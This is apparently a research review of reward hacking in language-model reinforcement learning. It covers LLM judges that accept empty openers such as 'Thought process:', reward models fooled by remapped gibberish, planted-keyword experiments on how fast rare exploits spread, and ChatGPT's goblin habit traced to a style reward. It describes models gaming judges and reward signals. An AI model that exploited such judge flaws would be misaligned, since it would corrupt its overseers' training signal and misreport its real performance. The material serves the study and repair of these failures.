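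| Judge | Average, all ten strings | "Thought process:", lowest to highest benchmark | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 73–91% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 74–89% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 67–91% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 2–29% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 4–24% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 1–34% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 1–34% | 37.3% |

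GPT-4o accepted a blank space as the answer to 35.9 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and a colon as the answer to 24.4 percent. The commercial models in the table are several generations old, so current ones may do better or worse.

Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.88 and GPT-4o with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer choosing a judge by this measure would have had no reason to avoid the one that accepted two thirds of the empty answers.

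A larger judge is not necessarily safer. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but it was useless as a judge because it agreed with humans barely more often than chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that larger trained reward models were harder to overoptimize.

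Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own result, ignoring the response. If so, removing the question from the prompt should lower the false-positive rate. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH, a set of harder problems. It fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, so the hypothesis does not explain all the false positives. Many open-ended answers are also hard to judge without the question.

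Asking the judge to reason first was less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had each judge write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent, and its rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Voting can only correct errors that a judge makes less than half the time. If each of five independent verdicts is wrong with probability 0.2, the majority is wrong 6 percent of the time, but with probability 0.8, it is wrong 94 percent of the time. The experiment added reasoning and voting together, so it doesn't show which of them raised the smaller model's false-positive rate.

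Blocking the ten strings would not remove the flaw. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences for ones similar in meaning to the three English openers and tried a few on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step." got a YES on half of the GSM8K questions.

### The repair and newer judges

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it on examples of empty openers. They picked 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step answer to each. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which typically announces what the solution will do, and labelled it NO. None of these sentences matched the ten test strings. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples.

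The repaired 7-billion-parameter model accepted the ten strings 0.1 percent of the time on average and 2.9 percent at worst, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90. The repaired 32-billion-parameter model accepted them 0.8 percent of the time on average. The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000 examples, had already lowered the average from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors, including those on NaturalReasoning, where the earlier judge had accepted some strings about 11 percent of the time.

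Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tried the ten strings on newer open judges. Qwen3-30B accepted at least one of the ten on 79 to 98 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark. The range was 33 to 99 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 42 to 92 percent for the small model Gemma 3 4B. These figures count a question if any of the ten strings succeeded, so they are higher than averages over single strings would be, but the newer judges clearly still had the flaw.

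Li and colleagues also assembled hundreds of new short strings to which a language model would assign a high probability at that point in the text. Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge almost never accepted the original ten strings, but it accepted at least one of the new ones on 2 to 10 percent of questions. The repair therefore worked well, though not perfectly, against strings it had not covered.

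When Li and colleagues appended their strings to wrong solutions, the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23 percent of the results, and the repaired judge accepted none. The strings worked much better alone. This fits the idea that stopping early was essential to the original exploit, since an empty response contains no wrong answer for the judge to detect.

### Flaws that exist and flaws that sampling reaches

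A judge's flaws are separate from a policy's chance of finding them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalizes this distinction for verifiers, the programs or judges that mark each answer as right or wrong. For each question, the set of wrong answers that the verifier accepts stays fixed throughout training, but the probability that the policy samples from that set changes. If that probability starts at practically zero, training has no wrongly accepted answers to reinforce, even though the flaw exists.

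Li and colleagues' training runs illustrate the role of chance. They trained a model against the unrepaired Qwen3-30B judge with ten random seeds on each of two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. They did not supply any of their strings, so the model had to find an exploit itself. The judge had the same flaw in every run, but training collapsed into false positives in 5 of the 10 runs on MATH and 3 of the 10 on GSM8K. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to reject strings like these, none of 20 further runs collapsed.

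*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme flaw. The attack targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark. The model gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of +17.48. It gave strings of meaningless fragments in several languages an average of +33.64, and 97.6 percent of these strings outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

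A model trained in the usual way would be very unlikely to write such strings. If each of 2,048 tokens had a 1 percent chance, the whole string's probability would be about 10^−4096. Many different strings might score equally well, but they are a tiny fraction of all gibberish. Random sequences of 2,048 tokens averaged −3.42, and none beat GPT-5. A KL penalty would also count heavily against the high-scoring strings, as it would against the improbable strings that Kwa and colleagues found by adversarial search.

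Zhang and colleagues reached them by changing which text the policy's output stood for. The policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote a response as usual, in the form of a list of token numbers. The researchers then looked up those numbers in the reward model's vocabulary, where they stand for different tokens, like a substitution cipher. The reward model scored the resulting gibberish, and GRPO, with no KL penalty, trained the policy on that score. Fluent text was as easy to sample as before, but the reward model now received it as gibberish. This changed the policy's chance of reaching the reward model's flaws without changing the reward model itself.

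A second version shuffled the vocabulary at random and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the attacker. Before training, the scrambled responses averaged −18.15, but about 1.1 percent of them outscored GPT-5, so sampling could already find high-scoring responses. By the end of training, the average was +43.78 and all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5.

The policy may not even have needed a rare response that contained the full exploit. The reward model gives a continuous score, so in a group of eight bad responses some score higher than others, and GRPO makes those more likely. A policy can therefore move gradually towards an exploit before it has ever sampled the full version. A judge that outputs only YES or NO gives no partial credit, so an exploit has to succeed at least once before training can reinforce it. The rare-response explanation fits that kind of judge better.

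Even when a judge only passes or fails an answer, training can lead to an exploit gradually if small changes make a pass more likely. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports a training run in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the complexity caused the judge to pass wrong ones. The growing complexity suggests that the agent reached the exploit in many small steps. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped the exploit.

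The distinction between existing and reachable flaws also helps explain why studies of imperfect judges disagree. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two groups of findings. In one, training is robust to false positives and any hacking comes from habits the model already had, while in the other, training amplifies hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) adds a case to the first group. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every rollout. Errors that didn't change the ranking of responses, including those of a language-model judge, did no harm.

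*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that training outcomes depend more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. Suppose a judge passes 20 percent of wrong answers at random. No wrong answer is more likely to pass than a correct one, so training still favours correct answers. Now suppose a judge is perfect except that it always passes empty openers, which make up 1 in 10,000 responses at first. Its initial error rate is only 0.01 percent, but the policy can pass every question by giving an empty opener.

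### Stray tokens in self-graded stories

Fragments of foreign text can also appear without anyone scrambling the vocabulary. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as judge. In their baseline, the judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model's did not improve consistently. The model's output became less varied and more repetitive, and a few stories contained non-English tokens in the middle of English sentences. In one, a stray token appeared in place of the length of a reporter's career.

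Motwani and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the example does not establish that the judge preferred stories with such tokens. The tokens could instead be a side effect of training that had pushed the model too far in other ways. Comparing the judge's scores for the same story with and without the token would help show whether the judge favored it.

The sampling settings are also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on low-ranked tokens. During training, the model could draw only from its 20 most likely tokens at each position, and among those only from the top few that together held 80 percent of the probability. A foreign token ranked 500th could not have appeared in a rollout. Either the token already ranked high in some contexts, or other changes to the model raised its rank until it could be sampled.

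Motwani and colleagues' method makes the judge compare stories in pairs and adds a new criterion every 100 steps, so the policy has less time to exploit any one criterion. With it, the model's output kept 93 percent of its initial entropy, a measure of variety, compared with 73 percent for the baseline. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's stories 70.5 percent of the time.

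## A planted keyword that training amplifies from almost nothing

The initial rate of the empty-answer exploit is unknown. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li of Prime Intellect planted an exploit and measured its initial rate. Li gave a small language model a hidden reward for using one particular word, never mentioned the word in the prompt, and recorded how quickly the word spread. Li needed no judge to detect the exploit, because a response either contains the word or doesn't.

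The model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch of 128 rollouts, or 12,800 rollouts in all. In the standard set-up, the reward was

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score,

where the visible score measures success on the task in the prompt, the hidden score is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight on the hidden score. A run took about half an hour and cost less than a dollar.

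### Six words in a forest story

To vary the initial rate, Li asked the model for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each of six runs.

| Rewarded word | Initial rate | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

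The share of stories containing "Tuesday" rose from about one in 640 to nearly half. Sampling reached a behaviour that the model seldom showed, and training made it common, which is direct evidence for two steps in the rare-response explanation.

The table is weaker evidence about how onset depends on the initial rate. "Whisper" started above 50 percent, so its onset of zero is not evidence about training. That leaves five words, with one onset each. The three lowest rates also match one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples. If that is how Li measured them, they are very imprecise. A word that appears once in 640 samples could plausibly have a true rate from 0.004 to 0.9 percent, and one that appears three times, from 0.1 to 1.4 percent.

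Li concludes that when the initial rate is above 1 percent, each doubling saves about three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1 percent. The table doesn't show this flattening. Each halving of the initial rate adds about 3 steps between "Forgotten" and "Midnight", 15 between "Midnight" and "Ocean", about 2 between "Ocean" and "Copper", and more than 57 between "Copper" and "Tuesday". Only "Ocean" and "Copper" suggest a plateau, and their initial rates are too uncertain to tell apart.

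The words also differ in how well they suit the story. "Copper" fits easily into a forest, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it changed almost nothing else. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Li interprets this as a move from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday is less out of place. "Tuesday" may therefore have been slow partly because the model had to learn a different kind of story. Experiments with a coding model also suggest that the initial rate alone does not determine onset.

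### How fast a rare behaviour should grow

A very simple model predicts how much longer a rarer behaviour should take. Suppose a response either contains the word, with probability p, or doesn't, and that training adjusts a single number θ, called a logit:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If a response with the word earns 1 and any other response earns 0, the average reward is simply p. The plain policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning for language models, moves θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward. With step size η, each step gives

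change in θ = η p(1 − p)

change in p = η p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, the growth per step is about ηp². One factor of p appears because training can reinforce the word only when the model samples it. The other appears because the same change in θ moves a small probability less than a moderate one. Starting from p, the word takes about 1/(ηp) steps to reach 50 percent, so a behaviour that starts out half as common takes twice as long.

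GRPO divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. For a large group with scores of 0 or 1, this is √(p(1 − p)), so θ changes by η√(p(1 − p)). The time to reach 50 percent becomes about 2/(η√p), so a behaviour that starts out a quarter as common takes twice as long.

A multiplicative update is faster still. If θ rises by a fixed amount at each step, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a constant factor, and the time needed is about ln(1/p)/η. Dividing the advantage by the group's average reward has nearly this effect while p is small. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the corresponding weights on the gradient of p, which are 1 for the plain method, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1/p for maximum likelihood. Dividing by the average approximates the maximum likelihood objective.

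If the initial rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, onset takes about 100 times as long under the plain gradient, 10 times as long under GRPO, and twice as long under a multiplicative update. The next table applies the exact form of each law to Li's words, with the step size set so that "Midnight" takes 18 steps.

| Word | Observed | Plain gradient, 1/p | Divided by standard deviation, 1/√p | Multiplicative, ln(1/p) |
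|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| Copper | 45 | 84 | 41 | 25 |
| Tuesday | over 100 | 161 | 57 | 28 |

None of the laws fits all five words, but the 1/√p law comes closest overall. The multiplicative law is almost exact for "Forgotten" but far too fast for the rarest words, while the plain gradient is too slow for "Copper" and too fast for "Forgotten". If "Tuesday" counts as 100 steps, the ratio of observed to predicted time varies across the words by a factor of 1.7 under the 1/√p law, 3.6 under the multiplicative law and 4.9 under the plain gradient.

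"Tuesday" started at a tenth of the rate of "Midnight" and took more than 82 additional steps to take off. Li describes this as the same exponential take-off as the common words, only delayed, but with a constant growth factor the lower start should add only about 10 steps. The word's rate must therefore have grown by a smaller factor per step while it was very rare. Under the plain gradient, a run that starts at 0.16 percent spends 89 percent of its time before onset getting to 1.6 percent. That share is 69 percent under 1/√p and 36 percent under a multiplicative update.

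The good fit of 1/√p is not strong evidence that Li's runs divided by the standard deviation. According to Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms*, the default advantage in the company's training framework is the reward minus the group's average, with no division. The framework also offers division by the average, and Li doesn't say which setting the runs used. The optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the model, matters too. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, which can make small gradients count for more and bring a plain run closer to the multiplicative law.

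### Batches with nothing to reinforce

These laws describe average growth, but a real batch contains a whole number of examples with the keyword. At a rate of 0.16 percent, about 81 percent of batches of 128 contain no "Tuesday", and training on such a batch does not directly make the word more common. At their initial rates, "Copper" is missing from 67 percent of batches, "Ocean" from 55 percent and "Midnight" from 13 percent.

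Li attributes most of the delay for rare words to this early search phase. The wait for the first example is short, averaging 5.4 batches for a word at 0.16 percent. But one example raises the rate only slightly, so the second and third each take nearly as long to arrive. If the rate stayed at 0.16 percent, the first 20 steps would yield only about four examples. The onset also depends heavily on luck. Ten batches in a row have a 13 percent chance of containing no examples, so a repeat of the "Tuesday" run could easily have a very different onset.

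Empty groups also weaken the faster growth laws. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a lone example in a group of 16 an advantage of about 3.9, however rare the word is. At very low rates, nearly every group that contains the word contains it only once, so the average push on θ is proportional to how often such groups occur, and hence to p. The time to onset therefore scales as 1/p again, although it is about a quarter as long as it would be without the division.

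A word is in the slow regime when its rate is below about one divided by the group size. If Li's groups had 16 rollouts, four of the five words that started below 50 percent would have begun in that regime. If all 128 rollouts formed one group, the threshold would be about 0.8 percent, roughly where the observed onset times start to rise sharply.

Dividing by the group's average has the same problem. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *SERA* that with a limited number of rollouts, this method weakens the gradient most on prompts where the model rarely succeeds. If the model succeeds with probability p, N rollouts keep about 1 − (1 − p)^N of the ideal gradient, according to the formula in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. This is also the chance that at least one rollout succeeds. For a behaviour that appears in 0.16 percent of responses, 16 rollouts keep about 2.5 percent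 of the ideal gradient. Fast multiplicative growth is possible only once most groups contain an example of the behaviour.

### Is there a rarity floor?

Li concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for exploits, and that rare ones just take longer. The experiment supports this down to a rate of about 0.16 percent, at which a run of 12,800 rollouts should include about 20 examples even if the rate never rises. At one in 100,000, a run of that length has a 12 percent chance of including even one example, and at one in a million the chance is 1.3 percent. A run of fixed length therefore has a practical floor, which falls as developers draw more samples.

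The time to onset depends heavily on the growth law. Suppose "Tuesday" takes about 100 steps and another word starts at 0.001 percent. Onset for that word would come at about 180 steps under the multiplicative law, 1,300 under the 1/√p law and 16,000 under the plain gradient. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so a run of that length would be long enough under the first two laws but not the third.

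A slow method can fail altogether. For example, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a classifier on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 for the correct label. An untrained classifier choosing among 1,000 labels is right about 0.1 percent of the time, not far below the initial rate of "Tuesday". The plain policy gradient made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of samples per image, but dividing by the average reward worked well once there were enough samples.

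Rival behaviours can also delay a rare one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a problem with three possible actions. When the best action started at 5 percent and the second-best at 1 percent, the plain gradient came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When those probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. An exploit may similarly be delayed for a long time if honest answers score almost as well and are more common at the start. The paper's calculation used exact gradients, so the best action could never disappear by chance. In sampled training, an exploit that becomes rarer while its rival spreads may stop appearing at all.

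A KL penalty can hold an exploit at an intermediate rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the success rate under repeated GRPO updates can have several fixed points, levels at which further updates no longer change it. One of them is almost always 100 percent, but training does not necessarily end there.

At least one attempt to produce reward hacking through ordinary training failed. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes training Qwen 3 models, chiefly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on a data set chosen to elicit reward hacking, but reinforcement learning alone did not produce it. This doesn't establish a floor, because a longer run might have succeeded, but it is a reminder that Li's hidden reward was unusually easy to earn, since a single word was enough.

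### Why rare tokens produce large gradients

Rare behaviours grow slowly on average, but each rare token the model samples has a large effect on training. When the model samples a token with probability p, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − p. This gradient is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1 percent, but only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99 percent, because that probability is already close to its maximum.

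Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that this pattern extends through the whole network. Under mild assumptions, the size of a token's gradient at every layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − p. *GMTS* (2026) found that the gradient of a token's log-probability also tends to be larger where the model is less sure what to write next, growing roughly in line with the entropy of its predictions.

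A rare token can get a large push each time it is sampled and still grow slowly, because it is seldom sampled. If every appearance earns the same advantage, a token at 1 percent appears about ten times in a thousand samples at the same point and gets a push of about 1 each time, for a total of about 10. A token at 50 percent appears about 500 times and gets a push of 0.5 each time, for a total of about 250. The average push per sample is p(1 − p), as in the two-behaviour model.

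Yang and colleagues also showed that rare tokens interfere with common ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. In one test, they updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 25 percent. This changed the probabilities of tokens above 75 percent more than updating on those common tokens directly did. In ordinary training, slightly fewer than half of the common tokens with a positive advantage became more likely.

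One of their remedies multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a token with a probability of 1 percent keeps about half its advantage, and one with a probability of 99 percent keeps nearly all of it. Another updates the model on rare tokens before common ones. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the two methods together improved performance on the puzzles by 46.2 percent relative to ordinary GRPO.

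Suppressing rare tokens might reduce disruptions to training and exploits, but it would also hinder useful exploration, which depends on rare tokens too. Huang and colleagues found that GRPO tends to eliminate useful rare words such as "wait". When a rollout fails, GRPO penalizes a sensible "wait" along with the mistake that followed. Once the word's probability has fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the model samples it a tenth as often, so it has far fewer chances to appear in a successful rollout.

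Their remedy treats a token as noise if its probability is below 2 percent of the most likely token's. It adds a penalty that protects the remaining rare tokens, but only when they have a negative advantage. With this protection, Qwen2.5-32B trained stably for about 3,000 steps, long after training with many other methods for preserving variety had collapsed.

The filter uses only probability, so it treats a useful token and the start of an exploit the same way. If the most likely token has a probability of 50 percent, the cut-off is 1 percent, so the filter protects a token just above 1 percent but not one at 0.16 percent. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on reasoning tasks rather than reward hacking, so the filter's effect on exploits is unknown.

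### How clipping slows a rare token

Many training methods limit how much a token's probability can change in one round. GRPO uses a limit called clipping, which comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Training often makes several updates from each batch of rollouts. For each token, the algorithm divides the current probability by the probability when the model generated the batch. If the token has a positive advantage and this ratio rises above 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2, the algorithm stops reinforcing the token until the next batch.

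A limit on the ratio is much stricter for rare tokens than for common ones. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 1 percent, the ratio is 100, far above the limit of 1.2, although the probability has moved only about 1 percentage point. If it falls from 99 to 80 percent, the ratio is about 0.81, which is within the limit, although the probability has moved 19 points. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token at 8 percent, which can gain at most 1.6 points per round.

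Clipping limits how fast a token's probability can grow, but a rare token can still become common over many batches. If the probability can grow by at most 1.2 times per batch, a token needs at least 32 batches to get from 0.16 to 50 percent, and at least 47 from 0.01 percent. With an upper limit of 1.28, which some methods use to encourage exploration, the minimum falls to 24 and 35 batches. These figures are approximate because updates to other tokens can still change a clipped token's probability. Growth is usually slower because many batches don't contain the token.

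"Tuesday" took more than three times the 32-batch minimum, so a limit of 1.2 alone would not explain its delay. Li's runs may not have used such a limit. In later documentation of its framework, Prime Intellect describes a default that ignores a token only if the absolute change in its probability exceeds a set amount. A rise from 0.16 percent to 10 percent is a change of about 0.1, well within a limit of 0.3, so this rule does little to slow a rare token.

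Qi and colleagues proposed more permissive limits of this kind, as did *BandPO*, and both found that they improved mathematical reasoning. A looser limit helps a model learn rare but useful strategies faster, and it should also help the model learn a rare exploit faster if the exploit earns as much reward.

### A few large changes or many small ones

The "Tuesday" run also changed what kind of story the model told, so it is not a clean example of an exploit that depends on one unlikely token, even though the keyword is a single word. The forum post *Does reward hacking work via large rare behavior changes* suggests that learned exploits generally come from large changes in a few specific situations, such as when a model could decide to tamper with a test. If so, the post adds, a simple probe might detect a single internal signal for that decision.

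The best measurements of this kind come from mathematics. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with SimpleRL and DAPO, two versions of it that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. They gave all three models the same partial solutions to competition problems and compared each trained model's next-token predictions with the original's. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO.

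The few remaining positions accounted for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues had the original model write solutions but let the trained model choose the token wherever their predictions differed substantially. With SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per solution, or less than 4 percent, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, from 8 to over 25 percent, which roughly matched the trained model. Conversely, inserting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the whole gain. DAPO had improved accuracy much more, and matching it took about 280 replacements per solution.

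Changes that affect few positions can also be small. Where the two models' predictions differed, the trained model's top token was already among the original model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's top tokens had started with a probability below 1 percent, and almost none of SimpleRL's had. Training had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible. Clipping probably contributed to this, since a higher upper limit let more tokens rise from very low probabilities.

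These findings suggest that training makes moderate changes at a few dozen to a few hundred positions, a pattern between the two that the forum post contrasts. They count against the idea that reinforcement learning works mainly by promoting very unlikely tokens. But these models learned to solve problems correctly, which takes many good decisions in a row, whereas an exploit may need only one. The 5 percent of DAPO's top-ranked tokens that started below 1 percent probability could also matter disproportionately. Repeating the token-swapping experiment on a model that had learned an exploit would show how many of its choices the exploit depends on.

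### Specification or dynamics

Reward hacking is usually blamed on a score that fails to capture what the designers want, and the usual remedy is to write a better one. Li argues that training dynamics also matter, because the same flawed score can lead to very different results depending on how easy the intended task is to learn.

To test this, Li used "silver" as the hidden word and gave the model a more structured task. One prompt asked for a short piece about exercise that met nine conditions, such as being in lowercase, containing no commas and having exactly five sentences. Li kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same across runs but varied how the nine conditions contributed to the visible score.

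| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half the responses used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all nine checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the task was too hard to earn any reward and slowest when the model could steadily improve. The smaller differences may be noise, because a run in another experiment with no system message and apparently the same task took 64 steps, compared with 58 here. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is less likely to be noise.

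Li attributes this to the visible and hidden rewards competing for a limited amount of learning signal. If every rollout gets the same visible score, only the hidden word distinguishes them. This explanation is correct for GRPO when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 contains "silver" and earns a bonus of 0.2. If all the visible scores are equal, the bonus gives that rollout an advantage of 3.9. If the visible scores vary independently of the bonus with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bonus adds only about 1.7 to its advantage.

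Without that division, the gradients of the two rewards add up, and an improving visible score does not reduce the hidden one's contribution. Competition between them must then have another source, such as the optimizer's rescaling or a conflict between using the word and doing the task. Prime Intellect's framework does not divide by default, so the results are consistent with Li's explanation but do not confirm it.

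Li also found that the variance of the hidden score peaked within two steps of onset in every run where the exploit took over, and treats this peak as the mechanism of hacking. However, the variance of a score of 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), which is greatest when the rate p is 50 percent. Onset is defined as the point where the rate reaches 50 percent, so the peak has to coincide with onset.

Two attempts to discourage the exploit backfired. In one, Li added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which "silver" does. This made the visible task harder, and the exploit spread more readily. In the other, Li told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and onset moved from step 64 to step 41. In a 3-billion-parameter version of the model, the same instruction moved onset from step 66 to step 53. Li suggests that mentioning metals primes the model to write "silver", particularly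 in small models that handle "do not" poorly. If so, the instruction should have raised the word's initial rate, which would be easy to check by sampling before training.

A system message that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern had inconsistent effects. The smaller model began hacking at step 51, while the larger one did not begin within 100 steps. Li treats the larger model's slower hacking as a sign of its greater capacity, but with no system message the two models began hacking only two steps apart.

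These results add training dynamics to the specification view but don't replace it. Every run had the same flaw, a hidden reward for an irrelevant word, and if w were zero there would be nothing to exploit. Changing the visible score only doubled the time to onset, and even the slowest version reached 50 percent within 100 steps. Setting tasks at a suitable difficulty can therefore delay the exploit, which may be enough in a short run. Over thousands of steps, a delay of about 40 steps makes little difference unless the developers use it to find and correct the reward.

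## Goblins in ChatGPT and cheats in demonstration data

Li planted the rewarded word on purpose, but ChatGPT picked up a similar habit by accident. Starting with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives examples including "sensible little goblin" and a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to its source.

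### A reward for playful style

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include both words in a check of its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time. There was a larger rise with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

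Most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Choosing it added a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's message, with standing instructions to be an enthusiastic mentor who uses language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

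OpenAI had trained its models to adopt this personality with a reward for nerdy style. To find out whether that reward was responsible, its staff used the coding agent Codex to compare responses sampled during reinforcement learning. They compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2 percent of the data sets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses with either word.

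OpenAI compared responses to the same task, so the higher scores can't be explained by creatures coming up more often on tasks with high scores. But the responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which could explain the scores. Scoring the same response with and without its goblin would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. OpenAI also doesn't say how large the difference in score was. Mother Jones describes the reward as based on rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people, a reward model or a judge produced it.

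OpenAI concedes that one "little goblin" can be charming, but ChatGPT used the metaphor too often. A reward that scores one response at a time can't penalize this, because the score doesn't depend on how many other responses contain it.

The rate of the habit before training is unknown. The token that begins "goblin" is presumably unlikely at almost every point in an ordinary answer, but a long answer has many such points. If the token had a probability of 1 in 100,000 at each of 500 positions, about one answer in 200 would contain it, so a training run would sample it often.

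### How the word left the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins more often without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion.

The logit from the keyword experiment helps explain this. Suppose the log-odds of a goblin are the sum of one term that depends on the prompt and another that all prompts share. If training raises the shared term enough to triple the odds, a rate of 3 percent under Nerdy becomes 8.5 percent, and a rate of 0.03 percent elsewhere becomes 0.09 percent. Both rates nearly triple. If training had changed only the term for the Nerdy prompt, the rate elsewhere would have stayed the same.

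The released models show a less even pattern. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* uses one of OpenAI's charts to report that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881 percent under Nerdy, 737 percent under Quirky, 265 percent under Friendly and 64 percent under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The two comparisons measure different things, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ in much more than the Nerdy reward, and other training may have made the businesslike personalities plainer. Still, the chart suggests that part of the habit remained specific to the Nerdy prompt and similar prompts.

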